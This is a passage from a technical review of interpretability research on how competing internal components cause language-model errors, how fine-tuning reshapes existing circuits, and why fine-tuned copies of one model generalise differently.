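In *Failure by Interference*, Rai and colleagues studied seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters: CodeLlama-7b, Llama2-7b, Pythia-6.9b and four sizes of GPT-2. The models had to finish a line of Python code such as "print(str(str(456", which needs three closing parentheses. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it has to choose among four answers. All the models did almost perfectly when the line needed one or two. Most did badly when it needed three or four, and none of the GPT-2 models correctly finished any line that needed four.

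The researchers scored individual attention heads and MLP neurons by applying the unembedding to each one's output. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it gave the right token at least as high a logit as any of the other three. They called a component reliable on a subtask, such as closing three parentheses, if it was correct on at least 70 percent of the prompts.

Reliable components were rare, and most were reliable on only one subtask. Across all seven models, 169 heads were reliable on at least one subtask, and 145 of those were reliable on just one. In CodeLlama-7b, which has 1,024 heads, 27 were reliable on one subtask, six on two, and one on all four. The head that was reliable on all four, head 0 in layer 30, attends mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis is still open. It was correct almost 100 percent of the time, while the whole model averaged 96 percent.

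However, a head can be reliable on one subtask without working out how many parentheses a line needs. A head that always favours three would score 100 percent on lines that need three and zero on the rest, and many of the 145 heads could have a fixed preference like this. Rai and colleagues therefore reserve the term "sound mechanism" for components that are reliable on at least two subtasks.

Neurons are also limited by their fixed output vectors. Each neuron can only promote one group of tokens when its activity is positive and another when it is negative. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama has an average activity of −1.04 on lines that need one parenthesis, where it promotes the token for one parenthesis. On lines that need four, its average activity is +1.29, and it promotes the tokens for both three and four. Rai and colleagues call this "noisy promotion". No neuron in any of the models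 was reliable on more than two subtasks.

They also checked how selective the components were, counting a component as promoting a token if it gave that token at least half the logit of its highest-ranked token. A few components usually promoted the right number of parentheses when it was needed, but none promoted a number only when it was right. The model's answer therefore comes from adding the logits from many imprecise components, and the total for the right token can easily be smaller than the total for a wrong one.

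### Strengthening the reliable heads

To test this account, Rai and colleagues developed a method called RASteer. It ranks heads first by how many subtasks they are reliable on, then by how well they promote correct tokens without promoting incorrect ones. It then multiplies the outputs of the highest-ranked heads by a fixed factor between 1.1 and 2. The researchers chose the heads and the factor using separate examples and used the same heads for all four subtasks.

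Strengthening only ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from zero to about 100 percent on lines that needed three or four parentheses. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100 percent on every subtask, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed almost perfect, so the method did not simply make the models write more parentheses. Strengthening neurons alone did little, especially in the smaller models.

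The researchers also tested three of the models, with 20 heads strengthened, on HumanEval, a standard test of writing short programs. CodeLlama's score changed from 30.5 to 29.9 percent, Pythia's from 10.4 to 11.0 percent, and Llama2's from 11.6 to 17.1 percent.

The gains in arithmetic were smaller. With 30 heads strengthened, Pythia-6.9b improved from 14.4 to 34.7 percent on multiplication and from 25.4 to 31.7 percent on addition. Llama3-8b improved from 74.1 to 80.1 percent on multiplication but only from 82.3 to 84.3 percent on addition. GPT-2 XL stayed at zero on addition and subtraction.

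The arithmetic results are informative because there are hundreds of possible answers. A fixed multiplier contains no information about the answer to a particular problem, so it can help only if something in the model already favours that answer. Pythia therefore contained some relevant information for many of the multiplication problems it got wrong.

But this does not prove that faulty components cause the errors. Strengthening the votes for the right answer enough will make a negative margin positive, regardless of where the opposing votes come from. They could come from a rival rule or from a general preference for shorter runs of parentheses, which are presumably more common in code. RASteer does not remove or weaken the opposing components, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

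The strengthened heads are not necessarily the ones that matter most in normal operation. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads could raise accuracy on four parentheses to about 100 percent. The researchers see this as evidence of redundancy.

The method also failed in ways the account doesn't explain. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium have the same number of heads that are reliable on four parentheses, and their 60 highest-ranked heads are about equally selective. Yet strengthening those heads fixed only GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening five further heads that affect the output only by changing what later components compute reduced accuracy from about 100 to 4 percent. A simple sum of votes leaves out these indirect effects. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their additive assumption may miss them, and that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate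 how well RASteer works.

Not all the errors in this study are scattered, either. The GPT-2 models failed on every line that needed four parentheses, because the wrong votes always outweighed the right ones. The margin account predicts scattered errors only if the votes are nearly balanced, so that small differences between inputs decide the outcome.

### Right and wrong paths in longer problems

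A more direct test is to remove the components that support the wrong answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* for problems that models solve by writing out intermediate steps. They tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks, including multiplying long numbers and tracking a state through up to 50 actions. Accuracy fell as the problems needed more steps, even though the kind of step stayed the same.

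In each task, most of the additional errors were of one or two types. In the 50-action problem, 78.6 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name. Because the errors were concentrated in this way, the researchers could compare internal activity at the same kind of position when the model wrote the right token and when it wrote the wrong one. The model's probabilities were typically more spread out when it was wrong, as we would expect if several answers were closely matched.

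Late in the network, six of the ten heads that contributed most to the answer were the same in both cases. When the model was wrong, two of these heads still supported the right token. The right token's average rank in their output was 4.33, close behind the wrong token's at 2.47.

The researchers then set individual heads to zero at every position. A few heads in early layers were necessary for both right and wrong answers, but the other important heads were almost entirely different for the two. On problems the model had got wrong, removing any one of four heads that supported wrong answers raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. In new samples from this task and from multiplication, removing such heads corrected many errors and left most right answers intact. After one of these removals, 14 of the 15 most important heads matched those in problems the model had originally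 answered correctly, which suggests that the usual route had taken over.

Li and colleagues turned this into a method for correcting a model while it generates text. A small second model chooses which heads to remove whenever the main model is uncertain about the next token. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over the seven tasks from 41.7 to 48.5 percent. Accuracy reached 61.3 percent with exact information about where the errors were. The right head to remove depended on the input, and choosing at random worked less well.

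Removing heads does more than discard the model's first choice. The researchers tested whether the right token was simply ranked second, so that any disturbance would move it to first, by ruling out the model's first choice and letting it choose again. This helped slightly in the 50-action task but made multiplication considerably worse.

This is better evidence of competition than RASteer provides. But if only two tokens are likely, their probabilities must add up to nearly 1, so almost any head that supports the wrong token will seem to suppress the right one. Several of the harmful heads are also in the first layer, so removing them changes the input to everything later. Li and colleagues did not work out the steps of a faulty route. They hypothesize that the harmful heads respond to local patterns that work as shortcuts.

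### Wording that brings up another task

Routes can also compete over which task the model does. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model may do a task well with one prompt and badly with another. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at finding opposites of the same words could differ by a factor of four between prompts. The study used 13 models and 17 simple tasks, and its main results come from the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions.

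Applying the unembedding to the output of some attention heads, called "lexical task heads", gives words that describe the task. With the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", for example, one head's output decodes to words such as "cities" and "towns", not to "Tokyo". Other heads retrieve the answer itself. On average, 73 percent of the lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or only gave examples.

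Prompts that led to right answers activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly. To test whether this mattered, the researchers copied the heads' average activity from successful prompts into failed ones and amplified it. Some of the failed prompts then gave right answers, and more retrieval heads produced the right word. The average contained information about the task in general, not the answer to a particular question. So the model could do the task, but some prompts did not activate the lexical task heads strongly enough.

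Yang and colleagues then tested prompts that suggest two tasks. One prompt read "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The second example fits both tasks, because North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. The intended answer was the Bluesmobile's producer, Dodge, but the model answered "America". Prompts with this ambiguous example activated the heads for producers less and the heads for countries more than prompts with clear examples did.

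A similar test used pairs of numbers. When the examples showed that the even number was the answer, the model was right 94 percent of the time. When the even number also came first in every example, accuracy on new pairs fell to zero. But "choose the first number" fits the second set of examples equally well, so it is doubtful whether these answers are errors. The experiment shows how rival rules arise when the examples in a single prompt fit more than one.

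Evidence that the competing task causes the wrong answer is limited. Yang and colleagues call this part exploratory, and their repairs strengthen the intended task without removing the competing one. The method for finding the heads is also lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten tokens matches a list of words for the task in at least 10 percent of prompts. The heads accounted for 10 to 90 percent of performance, depending on the task.

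### When recognising a name overrides "can't answer"

Sometimes one route determines whether another can act. Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about unfamiliar people. Features for known people or things suppress this default, so the model can answer questions about someone like Michael Jordan.

A model can recognise a person's name but lack a particular fact about them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the name being familiar enough to suppress the default of declining to answer, even though the model lacked the fact.

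This error involves both competition between routes and missing knowledge. A stronger default would have led the model to decline, which would have been better. But changing the balance between the routes could not have given the model the title of a paper it did not know. The limits of the substitute-model method also apply here.

### Telling competition from a missing ability

These cases suggest that before attributing an error to competition, researchers would need to find components that favour the right answer on the failed input itself. A head that favours the right answer on average may still favour a wrong one on the inputs where the model errs. Researchers would also need to find components that favour the wrong answer on the failed input and show that these follow an identifiable rule.

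Removing the opposing components should then restore the right answer on new inputs, while removing other components with equally large contributions should not. The intervention must not supply the answer, as it would if researchers copied activity from a run in which the model answered the same question correctly. Li and colleagues' removals meet this last condition, and so does RASteer, because it applies the same multiplier to every input.

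It would also help to run the reverse experiment, strengthening a rival rule on a question the model gets right. If the rule causes the errors, the model should then give the wrong answer the rule predicts. Random damage would also lower accuracy, but there would be no reason to expect the wrong answers to follow the rule.

If the ability is missing, changing the balance between components should not help. Llama3-8B scored zero on Li and colleagues' long multiplications and stayed at zero even when their method was given the exact locations of the errors. GPT-2 XL also stayed at zero on addition with RASteer. These failures are consistent with a missing ability but do not prove it, because both methods change only selected heads. The necessary information could be in neurons or in combinations of heads that neither method changed.

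The addition errors may fall between the two explanations. If Mistral has no usable information about the units when it writes the first digit, changing the balance won't correct its guesses. But its 74 percent average on the difficult sums suggests it has some. If researchers could find the components that hold this information, strengthening them should improve accuracy where the tens add up to 9 and make little difference elsewhere.

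## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has routes. It could build a new route, strengthen an old one, or leave the old routes unchanged and adjust how much each adds to the logits.

These possibilities can look the same in testing but lead to different failures. Suppose fine-tuning adds a route that contributes 3 to the correct answer's margin, while an old route still subtracts 2. The margin is 1, so the model answers correctly. On an unfamiliar input, the new route contributes only 1, so the margin falls to −1 and the model gives the old answer. If fine-tuning had removed the old route, the margin would be 1 and the model would still answer correctly.

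### A wrapper over an old ability

In an early study of this question, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small transformers whose abilities they already knew. They either compiled a program directly into a model's weights or trained a model on strings from an artificial grammar.

In the main experiment, the model learned during pretraining to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9 percent of the counting questions were about the letter a and 0.1 percent were about b. The model was then fine-tuned only on questions about the number of b's. In some fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding 1. This shortcut correctly gives 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives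 5 for a string with four a's and nine b's, where the correct answer is 9.

Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining generally did well only on test strings that followed this pattern. Models that had counted b's more often learned to answer correctly without the pattern, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings didn't follow it.

Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for a small transformation, such as adding 1, that fine-tuning adds to an old ability. To check that the old ability, counting a's, was still there, they looked for the neurons whose removal most improved it. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate (the setting for how far each training step moves the weights), removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the old ability back and made the model worse at the new task. Self-repair can make a removal look harmless, but it is hard to see how deleting neurons could teach a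 model to count, so this is good evidence that the ability had survived.

When trained again on its original task, the fine-tuned model counted a's perfectly after about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. When pretraining had included more practice on b's, the ability to count a's returned within 100 to 1,000 steps.

The learning rate also affected how much survived fine-tuning. At one hundredth of the average pretraining rate, a simple probe could still recover the number of a's from the model's internal activity about as well as before. At one tenth, the probe did worse if the model had rarely counted b's in pretraining.

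The researchers then moved closer to ordinary language by training models to write children's stories and fine-tuning them to avoid plot twists. When they trained the models to write twists again, the twists returned faster than in a control model that had never seen any in pretraining. Some of the fine-tuned models had never stopped writing twists, which makes their recovery less impressive. The fairest comparison uses the two that started with twists in 12 percent of their stories, as the control did. After 30 steps of retraining, these two wrote twists in 56 and 44 percent of their stories, compared with 31 percent for the control.

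### The same circuit with better results

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) told the language model Llama-7B what was in each of seven boxes, using statements such as "The apple is in box F", and asked what one box contained. The model was right 66 percent of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, Goat-7B with low-rank fine-tuning and FLoat-7B with full fine-tuning, reached 82 percent. A third version, Vicuna-7B, was fine-tuned on user conversations and scored 67 percent.

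The researchers found the circuit in the original model by path patching, which replaces the signal along one connection with the signal from an unrelated prompt. They dropped attention heads that contributed little, leaving 72. They kept every MLP layer, so the circuit describes how information moves between words and leaves out much of how the model transforms it.

The same 72 heads worked in all the fine-tuned versions when the researchers replaced every other head's output with its average:

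| Model | Full model (% correct) | The 72 heads (% correct) | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads got almost nothing right. The original heads even did better inside the arithmetic models than all of Llama-7B did, but they did not account for all of the improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models directly, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original circuit.

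They then tested what the heads do by copying their activity between prompts with different objects, labels and positions. In all four models, some heads find the position of the correct object in the list, others pass this position on, and a last group uses it to retrieve the object. The extra heads in the arithmetic models had the same functions.

To find out which step had improved, the researchers copied activity from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the output of the fetching heads raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but that output already contains the answer. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably. This result is more informative because those heads mainly carry the object's place in the list. It also shows that the two models still represent positions in compatible ways.

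### New connections between old components

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies of fine-tuning used tasks the model could already do well, or fine-tuned on general data. They instead chose five kinds of mathematics problem that Pythia-1.4B did badly on. For addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18.3 to 79.2 percent.

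They compared circuits at successive points in fine-tuning by scoring every connection, or edge, between components. The method runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, in which a plus sign might become a minus sign. The score of an edge is

score = | (corrupted signal − normal signal) · average gradient |

The signals are the values the edge carries in the two runs. The gradient measures how quickly the model's loss changes as the signal changes, averaged over five points between the two runs. For instance, if the signal changes by 0.4 and the loss changes by 2 per unit of signal, the score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The score estimates the effect of replacing the signal without testing every edge separately.

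Wang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 5 percent of edges as the circuit. They counted the edges that entered or left it between consecutive checkpoints, averaged these counts, and divided by the number of edges in the initial circuit. They did the same for components. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of components, and both rates fell as accuracy improved. They conclude that fine-tuning creates a new circuit mainly by reconnecting components that were already in use.

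Part of the difference between edges and components may come from how change is measured. A component can stay in the circuit while most of its edges change. An edge close to the 5 percent threshold can also leave and return, which would count as two changes even if the final circuit looked the same.

Fine-tuning added and removed edges mostly in the middle layers and hardly changed the early layers. Wang and colleagues describe the early layers as a stable foundation for the new task, but they did not test what causes this pattern. One plausible reason is that the model has to recognise the same numbers and symbols before and after fine-tuning, and mostly needs to improve the calculation. That would fit Nikankin and colleagues' finding that middle and late MLP layers produce the answers to sums.

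Some practical evidence suggests that these layers matter. The researchers gave a larger low-rank correction to the five layers with the most edge changes than to the rest. Accuracy on sums up to 300 was 82.7 percent, compared with 77.5 percent when they chose the five layers at random. On number sequences, the figures were 92.2 and 81.7 percent. For multiplication and division, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

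These results conflict with those of Prakash and colleagues less than they seem to. A partly rewired circuit could pass the test of whether the same 72 heads are enough for the box task, because that test doesn't check how the heads exchange information. The tests of what each head does make a complete reorganisation unlikely in that task, but they would not detect every changed connection.

### From next-token prediction to masked diffusion

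Some further training changes the prediction task as well as the examples. A masked diffusion model fills in blanks in a text over one or more steps, using the words on both sides. Developers can make one by continuing to train an ordinary model that predicts each token only from those before it. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such models with their originals: Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA-7B with LLaMA-2-7B.

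They used four tasks, two of which depend mainly on earlier text. One is the name task from the study of GPT-2 small, and in the other the model must give a later year than the one mentioned. The remaining two tasks depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a required number, such as 6 × (8 − 4) = 24. In the last task, it fills in a phrase missing from the middle of a sentence.

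The researchers scored edges by the same method as Wang and colleagues and kept the top 1,000 in each model. The table gives the approximate number of edges that each pair shares, calculated from the reported overlap. It also gives the average layer of the important components, weighted by their scores, before and after the change:

| Task | Qwen2.5 and Dream: shared edges | Average layer | LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA: shared edges | Average layer |
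|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The name task kept the most of its old organisation. Removing the shared edges reduced accuracy on this task to 28.1 percent, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at about 92 percent. In Countdown, the important computation moved from the middle of the network to the early layers. Removing selected components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model lowered its accuracy from 91.2 to 35.2 percent, while control removals barely affected accuracy.

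Kong and colleagues conclude that training preserves old circuits where they still suit the task and reorganises them where the task requires using the whole sequence. The change in depth supports this better than the shared edges do, because Dream shares more edges with the original model on the missing-phrase task than on the name task, which is the opposite of what the conclusion suggests.

Even the change in depth is less certain for missing phrases. The average layer was ten layers earlier in Dream than in Qwen2.5 when Dream filled in the phrase in the usual three steps, but only about three layers earlier when it took two or four.

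The comparison cannot identify the cause either, because the training objective, the data and the way the models generate text all changed at once. The researchers also examined only problems that both models in a pair solved, so the results do not show which route produces the errors. For Countdown, both models solved about 20 percent of the problems.

### Skills that work alone and fail together

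All the training described so far changed the model's weights. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports problems that can occur when the weights stay fixed. The researchers taught models separate skills by learning a soft prompt for each one. A soft prompt here is a block of 20 input vectors that goes into the prompt like 20 extra words.

One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. Most of the skills worked almost perfectly alone. But when the researchers put two blocks into one prompt and asked for the combined result, average accuracy was at most 7.6 percent for each of the seven models tested. When the model applied the first skill, wrote out the result and applied the second in a separate call, average accuracy was between 88.2 and 100 percent.

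In the digit tasks, most of the wrong answers matched neither skill's result, which suggests that most errors did not come from one skill simply overpowering the other. Unfamiliar spacing was enough to disable many of the skills. An empty gap of 20 in the numbering of positions suppressed 63 of the 66 skills tested this way.

Training a skill alongside other learned skills helped mostly when it was paired with the same blocks it had trained beside. In two Qwen models, these pairs had median accuracies of 98.0 and 95.3 percent. When the researchers replaced the partner with another block that performed the same operation equally well alone, accuracy fell to 12.7 and 0.5 percent. Blocks that do the same job alone can evidently still affect the rest of the model differently.

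To find a cause inside the models, the researchers then copied activity from a prompt where the first skill still worked into one where the combination failed. In the three smaller models, copying raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases, but the best places to copy from and to varied. When they fixed one location for each model and measured only the logit of the first digit, copying beat every control in 7 of 39 cases. Preventing the model from reading the second skill in its early layers restored none of the 22 cases they tried.

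*When Skills Fail to Compose* reports that no single local mechanism it tested was sufficient to explain the failures. It also warns against concluding from this that the cause is spread across the network. An unsuccessful search rules out only the interventions that the researchers tried, and the cause could be in a place they did not test. Similarly, a successful repair shows what an intervention can do, but not how the failure normally arises.

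Further training could fix a pair of blocks but damage one block's original skill. After the researchers retrained one block on eight examples of the combined task, its median accuracy when used alone fell to between 0.9 and 23.0 percent. That accuracy stayed between 88.9 and 99.0 percent when training also included the block's original task, although this used twice as many examples.

### What determines how much changes

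The task seems to explain much of the difference between these results. Llama-7B already had a sound way to track boxes, and training on arithmetic improved it. Pythia-1.4B had no reliable way to do the harder sums, so its connections were more likely to change. But a model can also build on an old ability that fits the new task badly, as the letter-counting models did, if doing so gets the training examples right.

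The outcome also depends partly on how far the new training departs from pretraining. Converting a model to masked diffusion is a much larger change than fine-tuning it on sums, yet the converted model still performed the name task at a similar depth. The amount of change is hard to compare across studies because one study counted the heads that were sufficient for a task, while others ranked connections.

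Full and low-rank fine-tuning had similar effects. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B had the same accuracy on the box task and depended on the original circuit to almost the same degree. Wang and colleagues also found that edges changed more than components under both methods. Removing a low-rank correction restores the old model exactly, but an active correction could suppress an old route as thoroughly as full fine-tuning does. None of these studies compared the two methods on whether old routes return.

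Only the wrapper account directly predicts that an old route can determine the answer on unfamiliar inputs. In the letter-counting task, the old count of a's is still part of the calculation, so the answer should be wrong whenever the number of b's no longer tracks the number of a's. Jain and colleagues found that accuracy fell on such strings, but the model went back to reporting the number of a's only after they removed neurons or trained it again. This shows that an old route can survive and be revived, but not that it returns by itself on a new input.

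The other results are compatible with the return of an old route but do not predict it. In the box task, the old circuit remained the main one, so the fine-tuned models may keep some of its errors. An edge that drops out of the top 5 percent may still carry a signal, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it can affect the answer again. The failed skill combinations do not look like an old route returning, since most of the wrong digit answers matched neither skill.

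To show that an old route had returned, researchers could apply the previous section's tests for competing routes to it. Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model might also differ in how strongly they suppress the old route.

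## Why fine-tuned copies of a model fail on different inputs

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model can score nearly the same on ordinary tests but fail on very different sentences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, a small new layer that converts BERT's output into a label.

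On new MNLI examples, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, a pair of copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

Their results on HANS, the set of sentences that word-overlap heuristics get wrong, were far less consistent. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it:

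| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 72 | 45 |
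| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Every copy scored between 93 and 98 percent on overlapping pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first. The copies therefore fail by accepting too many pairs, as they would if they used a word-overlap heuristic.

All the copies failed on passives (the last row), so they seem to share a faulty rule. The other rows are harder to explain, because the same training produced some copies that nearly always failed and others that were usually right. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* likewise reports that the models' scores spread apart on stress tests instead of all falling by a similar amount.

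McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many local minima, which are settings of the weights where any small change would increase the loss. If these minima are equally good on the training data, small random choices determine where each run ends. McCoy and colleagues did not examine the copies' internals, so their results do not show whether the copies contain the same routes in different proportions.

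### Groups of copies with different strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for structure among the same 100 copies by mixing their weights in pairs. For copies A and B, they built models with the weights

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

for values of α between 0 and 1, and measured each model's loss on MNLI examples. If the loss stays low all the way from A to B, the two copies lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. For instance, if both copies have a loss of 0.4 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.6, the barrier is 0.2 high. The researchers measured the distance between two copies by the largest barrier on any stretch of the path, and used these distances to sort the copies into groups.

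The fine-tuned copies fell into two groups. The smaller group, with 12 copies, averaged 9.6 percent on the overlap sentences in the table, while the larger group averaged 30.1 percent. On ordinary MNLI examples, the smaller group averaged 83.9 percent and the larger group 84.4 percent.

The two groups typically failed on different sentences. Copies in the smaller group tended to do better on sentences that test a different heuristic, which assumes that the first sentence implies any complete clause it contains and so fails on the "if" sentences described earlier. Juneja and colleagues infer that the larger group had learned to recognise clauses and relied on them too much, while the smaller group treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

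Judging by the groups' averages and spreads, a copy's basin accounts for only about 30 percent of the variance in accuracy on overlap sentences. Most of the variation is within the larger group, where the copies closest to the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore overstates the link when it says that dividing the copies by basin is essentially equivalent to dividing them by their accuracy on these sentences.

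More training does not necessarily move a copy into the better group. Juneja and colleagues tracked copies during fine-tuning on a second task, recognising paraphrased questions. Copies near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted into the larger group, but those near the centre of the smaller group moved further into it.

The link between basins and strategies is weaker outside MNLI. In the paraphrase task, the two groups scored about the same on difficult examples (43.6 and 42.4). In a grammar task, 47 of 48 copies formed one group, and the remaining copy generalised best. Copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, did not form clear groups.

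Training BERT's new classifier before the rest of the network made the barriers between copies much smaller, but only slightly changed the distribution of scores on the overlap sentences. This suggests that barriers may accompany differences in behaviour without causing them.

### How equal training can produce unequal failures

An invented example with two routes shows how copies could differ on unfamiliar inputs without differing in training. A sound route has weight a and strength 1, so it always adds a to the correct answer's margin. A heuristic has weight b and strength 1.5. It adds 1.5b to the margin when it supports the right answer and subtracts 1.5b when it supports the wrong one. The margin is then

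a + 1.5b where the routes agree, and
a − 1.5b where they disagree.

Two copies start with different weights. Fine-tuning uses only inputs on which the routes agree:

| | Copy A, before | Copy A, after | Copy B, before | Copy B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound route's weight (a) | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| Heuristic's weight (b) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Margin where the routes agree | 2.25 | 2.90 | 2.25 | 2.90 |
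| Margin where they disagree | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

With two possible answers, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), and training lowers it from 0.100 to 0.054 in both copies. But on inputs where the routes disagree, copy A now gives the wrong answer, while copy B still gives the right one.

Each training step increases b, the heuristic's weight, 1.5 times as much as a, the sound route's weight, because a small increase in b raises the training margin 1.5 times as much as the same increase in a. Both copies therefore become less reliable on inputs where the routes disagree, and copy A fails first because it started closer to zero.

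The training loss depends only on the sum a + 1.5b, which is the same for both copies. Copy A's a is 0.15 lower than copy B's and its b is 0.10 higher, and these differences cancel exactly in the sum. The loss therefore has the same value and slope for both copies, so training changes their weights by the same amounts. As a result, the difference of 0.30 between their margins on the other inputs never shrinks.

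In this example, copy A starts to fail when its training margin passes 2.64, and copy B when its margin passes 3.42. If fine-tuning stops while both margins are between these values, only copy A fails. An in-distribution test would not reveal this difference, because the routes agree on all its inputs.

Adding training examples on which the routes disagree would make the copies' losses differ. If one example in a hundred were of this kind, the starting losses would be 0.105 for copy A and 0.104 for copy B. The difference is small, but training would now favor the sound route. McCoy and colleagues similarly suggest training sets that cover more kinds of sentence, or models with a stronger built-in bias toward some rules.

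With only two routes, copy B can never fail where copy A succeeds. Copy A is wrong when the heuristic is more than 1.4 times as strong as the sound route on a given input, and copy B only when it is more than about 1.7 times as strong. For each copy to fail on inputs that the other gets right, the copies must differ in at least one more way, such as a second heuristic that copy B weights more heavily. The two groups of BERT copies are consistent with this, since each did worse on a different heuristic.

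The example also doesn't explain where the starting difference comes from. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, it must have arisen during fine-tuning, because the copies all started from the same pretrained weights. In other cases, it could already be present after pretraining.

### Differences that begin in pretraining

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested how much of the variation begins in pretraining. They pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their starting weights and data order. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between city 6400 and city 8995. It never gave the cities' coordinates, so a model could only infer their positions from these statements.

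The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In every fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The out-of-distribution questions mixed cities from both regions. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

Random guessing gets 6 percent of these questions right, and always giving the most common angle gets 10 percent. Models that had never seen a statement linking the two regions reached at most 20 percent. Yang and Park therefore counted a model as generalising only if it scored above 20.5 percent.

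The models' final pretraining losses were all within 5 percent of each other, but their out-of-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Of the 278 models, 216 did not generalise, 47 scored between 20.5 and 30 percent, 12 scored between 30 and 40 percent, and 3 scored 40 percent or more. These are the highest scores each model reached during fine-tuning, so they somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. Models that failed on the mixed questions could still do well on new questions about a single region, where the median accuracy was 89 percent.

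Models with lower pretraining loss tended to generalise better (r = −0.41). To check whether loss explained the variation, the researchers fine-tuned 266 models from the point at which each first reached the same loss. Accuracy still ranged from 8 to 45 percent. These results correlated strongly with those from fine-tuning at the end of pretraining (r = 0.84), so most of the ranking already existed when the models reached that loss.

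The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, changing only the order of the examples, and the pretraining seed accounted for 90 percent of the variance. One of the best models always scored between 34 and 45 percent, and one of the worst always between 5 and 10 percent, but one borderline model ranged from 9 to 31 percent.

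That figure is probably too high for a typical set of models, because the researchers chose the seven models to cover the whole range. When they repeated the test with 43 randomly chosen models and 10 fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74 percent.

Neither good starting weights nor a good data order explains the result alone. The researchers paired each of ten models' starting weights with the other nine models' data orders and pretrained a new model for each of the 90 combinations. A model's original score did not predict how well its starting weights worked with other data orders, or how well its data order worked with other starting weights. They trained each combination only once, so individual results are uncertain.

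### Copying representations and copying behaviour

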